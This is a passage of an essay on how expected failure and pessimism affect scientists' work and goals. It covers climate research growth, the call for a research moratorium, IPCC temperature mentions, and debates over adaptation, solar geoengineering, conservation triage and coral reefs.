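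Scientists' beliefs about their own role better predicted whether they acted. In another survey, of 329 scientists from 41 countries, those who thought activism was compatible with being a scientist were significantly more likely to take environmental action. They often saw it as part of their responsibility as scientists. Springer Nature Research Communities' *Between Two Worlds*, which describes the survey, says that Dablander and colleagues' results support this finding. A scientist who is sure that catastrophe can be prevented may therefore still not protest because she thinks it would compromise her objectivity.

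Practical obstacles also mattered. *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* lists those that willing scientists reported, including a lack of time or skills, fear for their reputation or job prospects, burnout, and not knowing how to start. *Actions speak louder than words* adds that scientists were less likely to protest if they knew no one already involved. None of these obstacles is a belief that it is too late. Burnout is the closest to one, but people who expect their cause to succeed can also burn out.

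Climate researchers reported, on average, about twice as many civic actions as other researchers. Most climate researchers expect the world to miss the Paris limits, so knowing how bad things are evidently does not stop them from acting. But they may act more because they care more, know more activists or have more opportunities. Expecting missed targets is also not the same as doomism. To test Mann's argument among scientists, someone would have to compare those who think it is too late with equally worried colleagues who don't, and see which group was more active a few years later.

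### From the public to paid professionals

The results from the public probably exaggerate how quickly doomism would affect professional work. Someone deciding whether to plant another tree can stop at any moment without losing anything, but a climate modeller who loses hope still has a contract, a doctoral student and deadlines. Carrying on requires no new decision, whereas leaving means finding another job and perhaps giving up a professional identity.

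Professionals also have reasons to work that do not depend on the outcome. Suppose a volunteer and a researcher each get 5 units of motivation from the hope of preventing catastrophe, and the researcher gets another 20 from her salary and her interest in the science. If both decide that it is too late, the volunteer's motivation falls to zero, while the researcher's falls only from 25 to 20. She might still leave if she has an offer elsewhere worth 22. Doomism might therefore have a large effect on researchers with good alternatives and little effect on the rest.

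Unpaid work is more vulnerable than paid work when scientists lose hope. Scientists mostly did the activism that Dablander and colleagues asked about in addition to their jobs, and they mostly advise campaigners and write for the public on the same basis. A researcher who has given up might drop this work first, and then the difficult projects whose only attraction was that they might help, while still publishing at the usual rate.

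In other respects, a few minutes of gloomy reading is too weak a test of how pessimism affects professionals. They read about the problem every working day for years, and they know enough to notice when a reassuring message is wrong. Their pessimism is likely to be harder to change than a casual reader's after one alarming web page, and its effects could build up slowly.

McPherson himself kept writing although he believed extinction was certain. In *Killing the Natives* he says that the papers and books he has published since 2005 all point to humanity's near-term demise. The page carries the heading "Planetary Hospice", a reference to care for people whom doctors no longer expect to cure. His belief gave him little reason to study how to prevent extinction.

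## How much research continues, and which futures it studies

Scientists published more and more climate research even though most of those surveyed expected the world to miss the Paris limits. In 2021 three researchers called for a halt to much of this work, and hardly anyone seems to have joined them. Pessimism could still affect the futures that scientists study and how they write about them, but the evidence on both is hard to interpret.

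### Growth in publications

*Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx, 2016) identifies 222,060 papers on climate change published from 1980 to 2014. The number published each year rose tenfold between 1991 and 2010, while the number of papers in all fields roughly doubled, so climate change's share of published science grew about fivefold.

Counts of climate studies depend heavily on how one searches. *The overwhelming growth of climate change science*, a newsletter article, reports a count by the researcher Danial Khojasteh of more than 14,000 studies a year, whereas a team led by Max Callaghan found over 40,000 for 2018 alone. Callaghan thinks the main reason for the difference is that some searches cover only titles, while others also cover abstracts and keywords. Both counts rose quickly. Khojasteh's grew by over 10% a year from 1990 to 2021, doubling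 about every seven years. The University of Leeds' *New map grapples with rapid growth of climate change literature* reports that half of the more than 400,000 studies in Callaghan's count had appeared in the five years since the last IPCC assessment.

Conservation biology has also grown a great deal since Soulé's 1985 article.

Pessimism clearly didn't stop research, but it could have slowed it. Suppose the number of climate papers would have grown by 15% a year if researchers had been hopeful, and pessimism cut this to 13%. Over 19 years, output would have risen tenfold instead of fourteenfold. This would still look like a boom on a graph, and nobody could tell from the graph that there would otherwise have been more papers.

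Output can also grow while individual researchers do less. If a field grows from 1,000 people who write two papers a year each to 2,500 discouraged people who write only 1.6 each, its annual output rises from 2,000 papers to 4,000. Many newcomers to climate research came from other fields. Haunschild and colleagues found that papers in engineering and the social sciences increased fastest after about 2005. They also note that researchers in neighbouring disciplines tend to relate their work to climate even when it is mainly about something else, so some of the growth may reflect how papers are labelled.

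Funding can keep output high whatever researchers expect, because governments need forecasts either way. Failure may even create more work, since the heatwaves that can depress climate scientists also give them something new to study. Matthew England, who worked with Khojasteh on the count, said that if the world had stabilised emissions 30 or 40 years ago, there would still be a lot of climate science, but not necessarily exponential growth.

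Recent cuts to US research will make the counts even harder to interpret. Papers appear long after a funder pays for the work, so a drop in a few years could reflect grants that ended in 2025 rather than a loss of hope at that time.

### The call for a moratorium

The clearest proposal to stop research came from Glavovic, Smith and White (2021), in *The tragedy of climate change science*. They describe an unwritten contract between science and society, in which the public pays for research and the research helps to produce public benefits. They say this contract is broken for climate change. Governments accepted the science, yet carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 67% since the IPCC's first assessment in 1990. In the Covid-19 pandemic, by contrast, some governments took drastic action on the advice of scientists who had only partial answers.

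Glavovic and colleagues considered three options for scientists. The first was to keep collecting evidence and hope that governments would respond. They rejected this as unscientific, since decades of evidence suggest that more evidence does not produce action. Their second option was to do more advocacy, and more social science on why governments fail to act, but they found no sign that this would change things in time.

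The remaining option was a moratorium, in which scientists would stop research that simply documents warming and maladaptation (attempts to adapt that leave people worse off). They would also refuse to join another IPCC assessment until governments acted urgently and in good faith. Glavovic and colleagues admitted that this option was unpalatable.

The proposal grew out of discouragement. The journalist Raymond Zhong reports that the three men met in a New Zealand seaside town in early 2020 to plan a joint research project, and ended up discussing why research made so little difference. Iain White had looked up how much carbon dioxide was in the air when he was born in 1973, about 330 parts per million, and around 2000, nearly 370. He concluded that it would rise every year until he retired.

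Though they had lost faith in a method, they still believed in the goal. In the terms of the expectancy-value model, they no longer expected another report to achieve anything, but they thought that refusing to write one might. Their pessimism made them want to move their effort from one kind of work to another.

Glavovic and colleagues make a weaker case for the moratorium than against carrying on with research. They dismissed advocacy because there was no evidence that it would work in time, but they offered none that a moratorium would either. Grist's *Nobody is listening to climate scientists. What if they went on strike?* (2022) points out that successful strikers withhold something that people in power need. Withholding climate reports might not put pressure on governments that already ignore them. Kim Cobb, an IPCC lead author, told Grist that she doubted a "vacuum of knowledge" would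 work where a "fountain of knowledge" had not.

Andrew Dessler, a professor of atmospheric science at Texas A&M University, rejected the idea that scientists are owed action. He described the contract on Twitter: "They pay us to do research and we provide them with the results." On this view, governments can ignore the results without breaking the contract, but scientists who stopped work while still drawing a salary would break it. Dessler's version is also easier for scientists to live with, because they can fulfil it even if the world warms by 3°C. But it gives them no reason to prefer research that might help over research that won't.

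Cologna and Oreskes (2022), in *Don't gloss over social science!*, agreed that the world has largely failed to act on climate science, but denied that the contract is broken. They argued that natural scientists had done their job well and that powerful political and cultural forces were blocking action. They called for more research in the social sciences and humanities to expose those forces. This is close to the second option, which Glavovic and colleagues had rejected as too slow.

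The two sides are closer than the word "moratorium" suggests. *Scientists call for a moratorium on climate change research* (Glavovic, White and Smith, 2022), a version for the general public, cites Naomi Oreskes's own view that the IPCC's working group on physical science has finished its job and should close. Both sides would therefore cut back on documenting the problem, but they disagree about whether researchers should then study the politics or go on strike.

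Other scientists objected that climate research is useful even if governments never meet their targets. Susan Solomon, whose work in the 1980s helped lead to the agreement to restore the ozone layer, granted that the science of average global temperature might be settled, but told Zhong that "nobody lives in the global average". Aditi Mukherji, an IPCC author in Kolkata, said local governments in India were desperate for data and advice on what they could do. Edmond Totin, an IPCC author in Benin, thought he made a difference locally but not globally. Bad prospects can be a reason to do more research like theirs, because a town that expects 3°C of warming needs a flood map more than one that expects 1.5°C.

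Glavovic and colleagues partly accepted this. Their public version limits the moratorium to research that does "little more than document" warming and maladaptation, and in Massey University's *Empowering communities to face climate change*, Bruce Glavovic describes the target as science that merely documents decline. In Glavovic (2024), *A new season for climate change science and praxis?*, he adds that scientists should not stop all climate research and can do much with local communities. He also explains that the original article contained no plan for carrying out the moratorium because writing one would have been presumptuous. Without a plan, a scientist could fully agree with the article and still continue her research by deciding that it did more than document decline.

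### Whether anyone stopped

Glavovic decided not to take part in the next IPCC assessment. Zhong found in early 2022 that few others seemed ready to do the same, although many shared his low opinion of governments.

The IPCC continued its assessments and had no trouble finding authors. In 2018, more than three years before the call, it invited 721 experts from 2,858 nominees (IPCC, 2018). For the next assessment it had 3,771 nominees, nearly a third more, and appointed 664, all of whom accepted (IPCC, 2025). They will write and review the reports, due from 2028, as volunteers. The 2018 total was not unusually low, since the research institute IISD gives a figure of about 3,000 nominations for the 2010 selection.

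This rules out a mass boycott but not a small one. Governments and observer organisations make the nominations, so a few hundred scientists could have declined to be considered without anyone noticing. The field has also grown. If the number of climate papers kept increasing by 10% a year, it would almost double in the seven years between the two selections, so nominations may have fallen relative to the amount of research. But nominations had not kept up with research between 2010 and 2018 either, so there is little reason to blame the call for a moratorium.

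A list of nominees would also leave out people who had stopped studying warming without ever working for the IPCC, and nobody seems to have counted them.

### Hoped-for and expected temperatures

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) found in *Betting on the best case* that IPCC reports most often mention temperatures much lower than the roughly 2.5–3°C of warming that researchers expect this century. They used a computer to count every temperature written as "X°C" in the main IPCC reports published from 2013 to 2019. They then compared how often each temperature was mentioned with how likely that much warming was, using probabilities that the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman published in 2015.

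The probabilities depend on how much carbon dioxide ends up in the air. Jehn and colleagues mainly used 700 parts per million, which the world would pass by 2100 in many scenarios, and 550, which it would reach if governments carried out their stated policies. At 700 parts per million, warming of at least 3°C had about a two-thirds chance but made up just over 10% of mentions, and warming of at least 6°C had a 10% chance but made up less than 1%. More than half of mentions were of 1.5°C.

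The size of the mismatch depends on the assumed greenhouse gas concentration and on whether the count includes the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C, which governments requested and which naturally mentions that temperature often. When Jehn and colleagues excluded the report, the mentions roughly matched the probabilities at 550 parts per million. So much of the mismatch disappears for someone who excludes the report and expects governments to carry out their stated policies. The probabilities are also old, and newer estimates make extreme warming look less likely.

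Other errors in the count make the reports seem to cover very high warming more than they do. Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions of 5°C to 10°C by hand and found that many had nothing to do with global warming. One report mentioned 8°C only three times. One of those mentions was about local warming in the Arctic, and another was about the water temperature that suits salmon.

In a follow-up, Jehn and several collaborators applied the method to IPCC reports from the first assessment to April 2022. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C about equally often. The balance shifted toward lower temperatures in the fifth, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were above 2°C. Leaving out the special report reduced the share of 1.5°C only from 49% to 45%, so that report was not the main reason for the shift this time. The researchers also checked a random sample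 of 60 mentions of each temperature. For temperatures up to 4°C, about 70–90% of mentions referred to a change in the global average, compared with only 10–40% for higher temperatures.

Hardly any of the IPCC authors in *Nature*'s poll expected the world to keep to 1.5°C, though it makes up about half of the temperature mentions in the sixth assessment. The attention to 1.5°C therefore does not show that the scientists had become hopeful. Jehn and colleagues think the main reason for it is that researchers were giving policymakers what they wanted. The IPCC writes for governments, which adopted 2°C as a goal in 2010 and added 1.5°C in 2015. They also suggest that climate scientists understate bad news because well-funded campaigns have accused them of alarmism, and that the IPCC's need for consensus makes its reports cautious.

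### The high-emission scenario

Critics of the two studies say that climate impact researchers have, if anything, been too pessimistic. Much of the research uses RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions that leads to a little over 4°C of warming by 2100. Some studies combine it with a future in which poor countries hardly grow richer and so cannot afford to adapt. The critics argue that this combination is inconsistent, because a world with so little growth would not emit that much. They conclude that warming of more than 3°C is far from neglected.

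Both sides can be right, because a sentence can discuss RCP8.5 without naming a temperature. In a report with 100 sentences about the future, fifty might describe failed harvests "under RCP8.5", forty might mention the 1.5°C goal and ten might discuss 3°C. A computer count of temperatures would find that 80% of mentions were of 1.5°C, although half the sentences were about a world more than 4°C warmer.

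The term "1.5°C" is also used in different ways. A chapter on cutting emissions may repeat it as the goal without examining what life at that temperature would be like. One critic suggested counting how often the low temperatures appear next to phrases such as "Paris Agreement". This would help tell the uses apart, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

Jehn's team did count mentions of the scenarios. Between the fifth and sixth assessments, mentions of RCP8.5 and of the lowest-emissions scenario rose somewhat, while mentions of RCP6.0, which lies between them, fell. That fits a third possibility, that researchers study the best and worst cases thoroughly and neglect the middle, where most climate scientists expect the world to end up. A scientist who runs a crop model under RCP8.5 is not necessarily predicting that scenario, since comparing two extremes also makes the effects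 of warming easier to detect.

Jehn and colleagues' finding that the gap at high temperatures is larger in the IPCC's reports on impacts still counts against the critics, who say RCP8.5 dominates those reports. The gap may be larger there because those reports name scenarios while others name temperatures. To find out, someone would have to convert each scenario into degrees of warming and separate the temperatures that researchers studied from those they only mentioned.

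In either case, the choice of temperatures is poor evidence of what scientists expect. Regardless of how hopeful anyone is, governments' goals push researchers towards studying low temperatures, and the convenience of an extreme scenario pushes them towards high ones.

### The tone of conservation abstracts

Abstracts in six conservation journals became significantly more positive between 1998 and 2017. Lennox and colleagues, in *Sentiment analysis as a measure of conservation culture in scientific literature*, scored 15,001 of them by averaging the results from four lexicons, which are lists of words that people have rated as positive or negative. Abstracts about species closer to extinction scored lower, which suggests that the method measures something real.

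*Sentiment Analysis of Conservation Studies Captures Successes of Species Reintroductions* (Van Houtan, Gagne and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar trend in 4,313 abstracts from 1987 to 2016 about moving or returning animals and plants to the wild. The team scored the abstracts using four lexicons combined with a neural network that takes account of sentence structure. Average sentiment rose, and from 2007 to 2016 it was clearly positive. "Success" contributed more to the scores than any other word. Van Houtan and colleagues take the trend as a sign that reintroductions are working better. Studies of giant pandas and otters, whose prospects have improved, became more positive, while studies of condors and tortoises did not.

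The two results are not fully independent, because three of the four lexicons were the same. Those lexicons were also built for general use, and conservationists use words differently. Lennox and colleagues suspect that abstracts about sharks and rays scored badly partly because the lexicons treat "shark" as a negative word. The neural network was trained on more than 10,000 film reviews. Both teams recommend tools designed for the field.

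Scoring single words also ignores what a sentence means. "Efforts to protect the frog had little success" describes a failure but contains two positive words, "protect" and "success". The opposite error occurs with "The disease no longer threatens the frog", where "disease" and "threatens" sound negative. Such errors might cancel out over thousands of abstracts, but not if writing habits changed during the period. Authors competing for journal space may have learned to present any result more favourably. A comparison with abstracts from an unrelated science would show whether the trend is specific to conservation.

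Abstracts about critically endangered species score lower, so the average would also rise if journals published fewer of them, even if nobody's outlook had changed. Reintroduction is one of the more hopeful parts of conservation, and teams whose animals all died may be less likely to publish. Van Houtan and colleagues say future work should test whether the scores reflect the success rates reported in the studies or just the state of the species.

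None of this contradicts the pessimism Pienkowski and colleagues found in their survey. A conservationist whose released otters survived can write a cheerful abstract and still expect her country to miss its 2030 targets. To connect tone with expectations, researchers would have to ask authors how hopeful they were when they wrote and compare the answers with the scores.

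## How expected failure changes research goals

Researchers who doubt that their field can reach its original goal sometimes propose another one. Many climate experts treated work on adaptation, which means adjusting to the effects of climate change, as surrender before the field came to accept it. Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, became a respectable research topic, but few climate experts want anyone to use it. Conservationists still argue about triage, which governments in New Zealand and New South Wales already practise in some form. Coral scientists mostly rejected a call to give up on the world's reefs, though some have since settled for keeping altered reefs functioning.

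### Adaptation

Policymakers regarded adaptation as an important option in the 1980s, but advocates of emission cuts then came to disfavour it for much of two decades, as Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) recount in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*. They quote a comparison with the religious right's distaste for sex education, because critics of both fear that preparing people for the consequences will encourage the behaviour. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to become US vice-president, called adaptation a kind of laziness and an "arrogant faith in our ability to react in time to save our skins".

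Gore had a practical worry that people would not manage to adapt in time. The comparison with sex education is about moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risks because you expect protection from the consequences.

Pielke and colleagues gave three reasons why the taboo could not last. Emission cuts would take decades to affect the climate noticeably, so some warming was coming anyway. People were also becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as population growth on coasts. And developing countries, which expected to suffer most, were demanding help with adaptation.

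None of these reasons requires giving up on cutting emissions. In the article's best example, planners in the Philippines worried about a projected sea-level rise of 1–3 millimetres a year while groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. At 5 centimetres a year, the land would sink half a metre in a decade while the sea would rise at most 3 centimetres, so a town there would need flood defences even if global emissions stopped immediately.

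For the same reason, Pielke and colleagues objected to treating adaptation as merely a cost of failed mitigation. Under the UN climate treaty, money for adaptation was supposed to cover only the extra harm from greenhouse gases. In the Philippine example, that rule would leave out most of the flooding.

Some critics still read the article as an argument for dropping mitigation. Inkstain's *Adaptation and Mitigation* (2007) criticizes the economist John Quiggin for misreading two of the article's co-authors, Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner, who had written that the two policies "must go hand in hand". A better objection is that nobody knew how much adaptation could achieve. *Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) argues that climate models could not predict local changes well enough to show which adaptations people would need. So nobody could say whether adapting would be cheaper or easier than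 cutting emissions, which the 2010 article takes as a strong reason to do both.

In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke quotes Gore telling The Economist that he used to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, but had changed his mind because poor countries needed help. The taboo on adaptation seems to have faded slowly, or at least journalists kept reporting its end as news. Forest Policy Pub (2019) noted a new article announcing that adaptation, "once derided", was gaining steam, much as Pielke and colleagues had written twelve years earlier.

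In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments adopted a global goal on adaptation alongside the 1.5°C limit. Adaptation may still have drawn some money and attention away from mitigation, but governments evidently could accept adaptation without renouncing mitigation.

### Solar geoengineering

In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen argued from the failure of mitigation. He began with a dilemma. Burning fossil fuels releases sulphur, which forms particles that reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming. But pollution particles cause more than 500,000 early deaths a year, so cleaning the air would save lives but heat the planet. The best solution was to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but Crutzen called attempts to do so "grossly unsuccessful". Stabilising carbon dioxide would take a 60–80% cut in emissions,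 which had instead risen by 2% between 2001 and 2002.

Crutzen therefore proposed research on putting a much smaller amount of sulphur into the stratosphere, where particles stay for one or two years rather than about a week. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had already cooled the earth in this way. It threw about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the earth's surface by an average of 0.5°C the following year.

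From the eruption, Crutzen estimated that each million tonnes of sulphur in the stratosphere offsets 0.75 watts of heating per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts, so the amount needed to cancel it is:

4 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 5.3 million tonnes

Because the particles fall out within one or two years, somebody would have to replace between half and all of them every year. At Crutzen's price of $25 billion per million tonnes, that would cost roughly $65–135 billion a year for as long as carbon dioxide stayed that high.

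Crutzen attached conditions to the idea. He said researchers should start with models and move to small outdoor tests only if the model results justified them. He also said that nobody should use the method unless it had proven net advantages, and that governments should not treat it as an excuse for weak climate policy. He still hoped that emission cuts would make it unnecessary, but wrote that this "looks like a pious wish".

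Other scientists and writers objected at once. Gavin Schmidt (2006), in *Geo-engineering in vogue…*, asked whether humans should respond to their influence on the climate by building an ever more elaborate system to control it, or whether the person rocking the boat should just sit down. Monbiot (2006), in *No Quick Fix*, warned that re-engineering the planet could cause a catastrophe as great as the one it was meant to prevent.

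Crutzen saw an advantage in being able to stop reflecting sunlight quickly if something went wrong, because the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. But if carbon dioxide had kept building up in the meantime, the hidden warming would return in those same few years. A generation that started late and on a large scale would leave the next one with little choice but to continue. Reflecting sunlight also doesn't remove the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic, and Crutzen accepted that dealing with it might require storing carbon underground.

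His article changed what scientists were willing to discuss. According to *Crafting a public for geoengineering*, researchers began to debate these methods openly in various forums, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, set up a working group that produced the report *Geoengineering the climate*. Mitigation has continued to disappoint, and SRM360 notes that carbon dioxide emissions rose again in 2025.

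As with adaptation, opponents worry about moral hazard. *Determining our climate policy future* describes one camp that fears these technologies will interfere with emission cuts and another that thinks a prudent society should hedge by considering every option. Studying the alternative shows little sign of weakening support for the original goal, at least among researchers. Merk, Poenitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral hazard behaviour*, compared how experts would divide a budget between climate policies. Experts on reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide did not allocate less to mitigation than other climate experts did, and the shares for reflecting sunlight were particularly low. But this was a survey exercise, and a politician looking for a reason to delay might behave differently.

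In a survey of climate negotiators and scientists, experts who were more pessimistic about mitigation and climate damage were less supportive of geoengineering, according to *The future of geoengineering* (Springer Nature Communities), Astrid Dannenberg's account of the study. She and Sonja Zitzelsberger had expected the most pessimistic experts to support it most. However, experts who expected severe damage in their home countries were more open to it. Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019) reports that the survey covered 723 people from 153 countries.

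One possible explanation is distrust. An expert who thinks governments are incapable of cutting emissions has little reason to trust them to maintain a sunshade for decades. Another is that some people are gloomy about everything, the tendency named in the title of Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022). Heninger, who wrote for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, was also surprised by the result. Expected damage at home is different because it gives experts more to lose personally if nothing is done. In a country that may become partly uninhabitable, a risky remedy can look better than none. But the survey recorded opinions only once, so it cannot show that experts changed their minds as they lost hope.

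Twenty years after Crutzen's article, experts still mostly want research on solar geoengineering without deployment. In *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, a survey of climate experts in India and the United States, 3% supported deploying it and 35% opposed it, while 44% supported deploying ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Most said that both needed more research. Crutzen persuaded many colleagues that they should study the fallback, but few see it as a replacement for cutting emissions.

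### Conservation triage

Conservation triage means allocating limited money partly by the chance that each project will succeed. Supporters favor it because they believe there is not enough money to save everything. In 2006, for example, New Zealand's Department of Conservation had NZ$32 million a year to improve the status of about 2,000 species known to be threatened, or about NZ$16,000 per species.

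Traditional rankings put species first if they were closest to extinction or especially valuable. Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*, objected that these rankings ignored both the cost of a project and its chance of working. Their method, which New Zealand's government was the first to use, gives each project a score:

priority = species weight × benefit × chance of success ÷ cost

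The weight reflects how much people value the species, for instance because it has few living relatives. The benefit is how much more likely the species is to survive if the project succeeds than if nobody acts.

Suppose an agency must choose between a parrot and a snail and gives both a weight of 1. The parrot project would raise the bird's chance of survival by 80 percentage points if it worked, but it has only a 30% chance of working and costs $2 million. The snail project would raise the snail's chance by 50 points, has a 90% chance of working and costs $0.5 million. With costs in millions, the scores are:

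parrot: 1 × 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.12

snail: 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9

The snail project scores 7.5 times as high as the parrot project. The parrot project would score only 0.4 even if it were certain to work, so experts' pessimism is not the only reason it ranks lower. To rank the parrot first, the agency would have to value it more than 7.5 times as highly as the snail.

Joseph and colleagues applied the method to 32 species. The budget covered 16 projects when they counted every species equally and 11 when they weighted species by value, because some of the money then went to more valuable species that cost more to save. New South Wales later used the same approach to rank projects for 368 threatened species.

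An early article in favour of conservation triage drew fierce letters. David Jachowski and Dylan Kesler, quoted in Talking Plants' *Can we keep all the pieces?* (2009), compared it to the original triage on 19th-century battlefields, where doctors let the worst-injured soldiers die when supplies ran short. They agreed that conservationists should spend money efficiently but would not accept extinction as an outcome.

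Bottrill, Joseph and colleagues (2009), in *Finite conservation funds mean triage is unavoidable*, replied that their critics had confused the question of how to spend the money available now with the question of how much society ought to spend. An agency can rank its projects and still ask for a budget that would pay for all of them. Bottrill and colleagues also denied that triage means abandoning species that are hard to save. The formula supports this, since a difficult project can rank highly if it is cheap or if the species would certainly die out without it.

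Michael Parr and others, writing for the Alliance for Zero Extinction, disputed the assumption that highly threatened species are hopeless or expensive to save. They cited the whooping crane, which was down to 15 birds in the early 20th century. Under narrow triage, conservationists might have given up on it, but by 2009 there were more than 500. A post on the Talking Plants blog responded by asking which species had gone extinct while conservationists were busy with the crane.

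The crane shows why an agency using triage would, over the years, correct estimates that were too optimistic but not those that were too pessimistic, even with better arithmetic. Suppose experts give a rescue a 5% chance of success when the true figure is 50%. The project's score will be a tenth of what it should be, nobody will fund it, and the species will die out, which will make the experts look right. If they wrongly give another project a 90% chance, the agency will fund it and discover the mistake. The agency could reduce the problem by funding a few low-scoring projects to check the estimates.

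Researchers also disagree about whether money is so short. Funk, Conde and colleagues (2017) argue that governments could feasibly and cheaply protect species confined to a single site if they acted soon. *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* (2021) likewise disputes that conservationists must give up some species because needs exceed resources. By contrast, ConservationBytes' *Fallacy of zero-extinction targets* (2022) calls a target of no extinctions naive at best, because species can die out long after people destroy their habitat. Past damage therefore guarantees future extinctions, and chasing the target could waste money on efforts that are bound to fail.

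*Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation* raises a further, political objection. It treats conservation as a game between advocates and opponents. Once some conservationists accept that species may be allowed to die out, a developer can argue that the species on a particular building site should be among them. Even if triage is the best way to spend a fixed budget, endorsing it publicly could shrink the budget or cause species to lose their legal protection. Bottrill and colleagues' distinction between the two questions is logically sound, but a finance minister can ignore it.

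Many conservation scientists seem willing to discuss triage. In a survey of 583 conservation scientists that Murray Rudd published in 2011, a majority agreed that the profession should consider criteria for triage, because ad hoc decisions could be even worse. *New Scientist* took this as support for considering whether to let some species go extinct. *Are conservation scientists ready to let endangered species blink out?* (CHANS Lab Views, 2011) disputed that reading with good reason, since a scientist can want criteria without being ready to give up on any particular species.

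In the same survey, 99.5% of the scientists thought a serious loss of biodiversity was likely under way, according to Scientific American's *We've Got Trouble! All in Agreement Say Uh Oh*. Only about three people did not, far too few to show whether pessimists are more willing than others to accept triage.

### Coral reefs

The Australian ecologist Roger Bradbury went further than the supporters of triage and gave up on an entire ecosystem. His *A World Without Coral Reefs* (2012) called reefs "zombie ecosystems" that would collapse within a human generation, apart from a few remnants. He argued that overfishing, ocean acidification or pollution alone could destroy the world's reefs, and that nobody had a real prospect of changing the course of these three forces in less than 20 to 50 years. More than 2,000 scientists, officials and conservationists had just signed a statement calling on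 governments to secure the future of reefs. Bradbury thought the hope of saving reefs was directing money to the wrong places.

Bradbury wanted to spend the money on studying what would replace coral reefs and how people could get food from it, and on preserving some of the reefs' genetic resources elsewhere. He also wanted to help reef-dependent communities and industries find other ways to make a living. Hundreds of millions of people in poor countries rely on reefs, so if he was right about the reefs' prospects, preparing those people early was humane as well as efficient.

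His colleagues disagreed with him about the reefs' prospects. Douglas Fenner, a reef scientist working for the government of American Samoa, replied on a coral researchers' mailing list. In *Are coral reefs really doomed?*, Fenner (2012) pointed out that Bradbury had left out the largest threat, mass bleaching caused by warming, in which heat-stressed corals lose the algae that feed them. Fenner also noted that some reefs were not declining. Living coral covered about 30% of the reefs in American Samoa and had increased slightly over seven years, and surveys of Indonesia, which has some of the world's largest reefs, showed no overall change.

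Fenner thought it possible, "maybe even probable", that most reefs would be degraded beyond recognition. But he argued that the outcome depended on what people did next, and he cited air pollution, acid rain and the ozone hole as problems that governments had tackled late but successfully. Ove Hoegh-Guldberg, whose research Bradbury had cited, also thought there was still time. In *New York Times op-ed piece* (2012), he expected that energy systems could change very quickly.

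Fenner's most practical objection was that Bradbury's alternative would not work. Algae and jellyfish cannot feed the people who now live on reef fish, and reefs are far too large to replace with artificial ones. Dead reefs also stop protecting the shore as the sea rises, and countries with thousands of islands cannot afford to build seawalls around them all. A fallback can be worth less than a small chance of reaching the original goal, and Bradbury had not shown that his fallback was worth more.

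In HuffPost's *Life Finds a Way*, the ecologist Carl Safina argued that giving up on reefs would mean abandoning work on overfishing and pollution, which was already succeeding in some places and was worth doing for other reasons. Clean water, for example, helps even if the reef dies. The argument for climate adaptation is similar but applies to success instead of failure, since flood defences help even if mitigation succeeds.

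Coral scientists later moved closer to Bradbury's view without accepting that reefs were finished. *Coral Reefs in the Anthropocene* (Hughes et al., 2017) described the challenge as keeping the functions that sustain reefs and securing what "highly altered" reefs can still provide to people. This aim is more modest than restoring the reefs of 1950, but it still requires living reefs. Pessimism may not be the only reason for the change. *What is Conservation Science?* (Kareiva and Marvier, 2012) had already argued that conservation should aim to improve human well-being as well as preserve biodiversity, because people now dominate the planet.

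Other researchers tried to change the corals. Fenner reported that in 2012 Madeleine van Oppen was asking whether corals could adapt fast enough to allow time for emission cuts. In 2015, van Oppen and several colleagues proposed "assisted evolution", which includes breeding corals that tolerate heat and exposing corals to stress so that they cope better later. Restoration projects also expanded, and divers grew corals in nurseries and planted them on damaged reefs. Many of these researchers aim to keep enough coral alive until the world stops warming.

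The next global bleaching event severely tested that plan. From 2023 to early 2025, heat strong enough to cause bleaching reached about 84% of the world's reef area, more than in any earlier recorded event. In the Florida Keys, the 2023 heatwave killed nearly all the remaining staghorn and elkhorn corals, two species that restorers had spent years replanting.

These losses make Bradbury's forecast look more plausible than it did in 2012, but they do not confirm it. Bleached corals can recover, and if a generation is 33 years, as Fenner suggested, the forecast runs until 2045. Bradbury also named the wrong main cause. The cause affects where to spend money, because planting ordinary corals makes little sense where the next heatwave will kill them, but breeding heat-tolerant ones might make sense.

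### Reallocation or resignation

Whether a small chance of success justifies continuing depends on the alternative. Suppose a charity can spend $10 million on protecting a reef, with benefits worth 100 if it survives, or on helping fishing villages find other work, with benefits worth 15 for certain. Protecting the reef is the better choice if the money raises its chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. If the increase is only 10 points, the charity should help the villages, even though protection might have saved the reef. The charity doesn't need Bradbury's certainty to make that decision. Certainty would be dangerous, because the charity would then have no reason to check whether the odds had changed.

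Timing also matters. If the charity can start retraining fishers in five years at little extra cost, but a neglected reef will be gone by then, it has a good reason to protect the reef first, even at slightly unfavourable odds. Switching early is safer when people can reverse the decision. Geoengineering research is easier to reverse than geoengineering itself, and leaving a species without funds for a year is less final than letting its last population die.

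In Malavasi's loop of resignation, people stop pursuing a goal without calculating whether they should. He thinks grief and crisis work can both lead to resignation, and that they reinforce each other. Emergency projects leave researchers too busy to examine why species keep disappearing, and the constant activity numbs their despair. Winning a grant or publishing a paper can start to feel like solving the problem. Replanting a reef after every heatwave could become this kind of work if it replaced efforts to limit warming.

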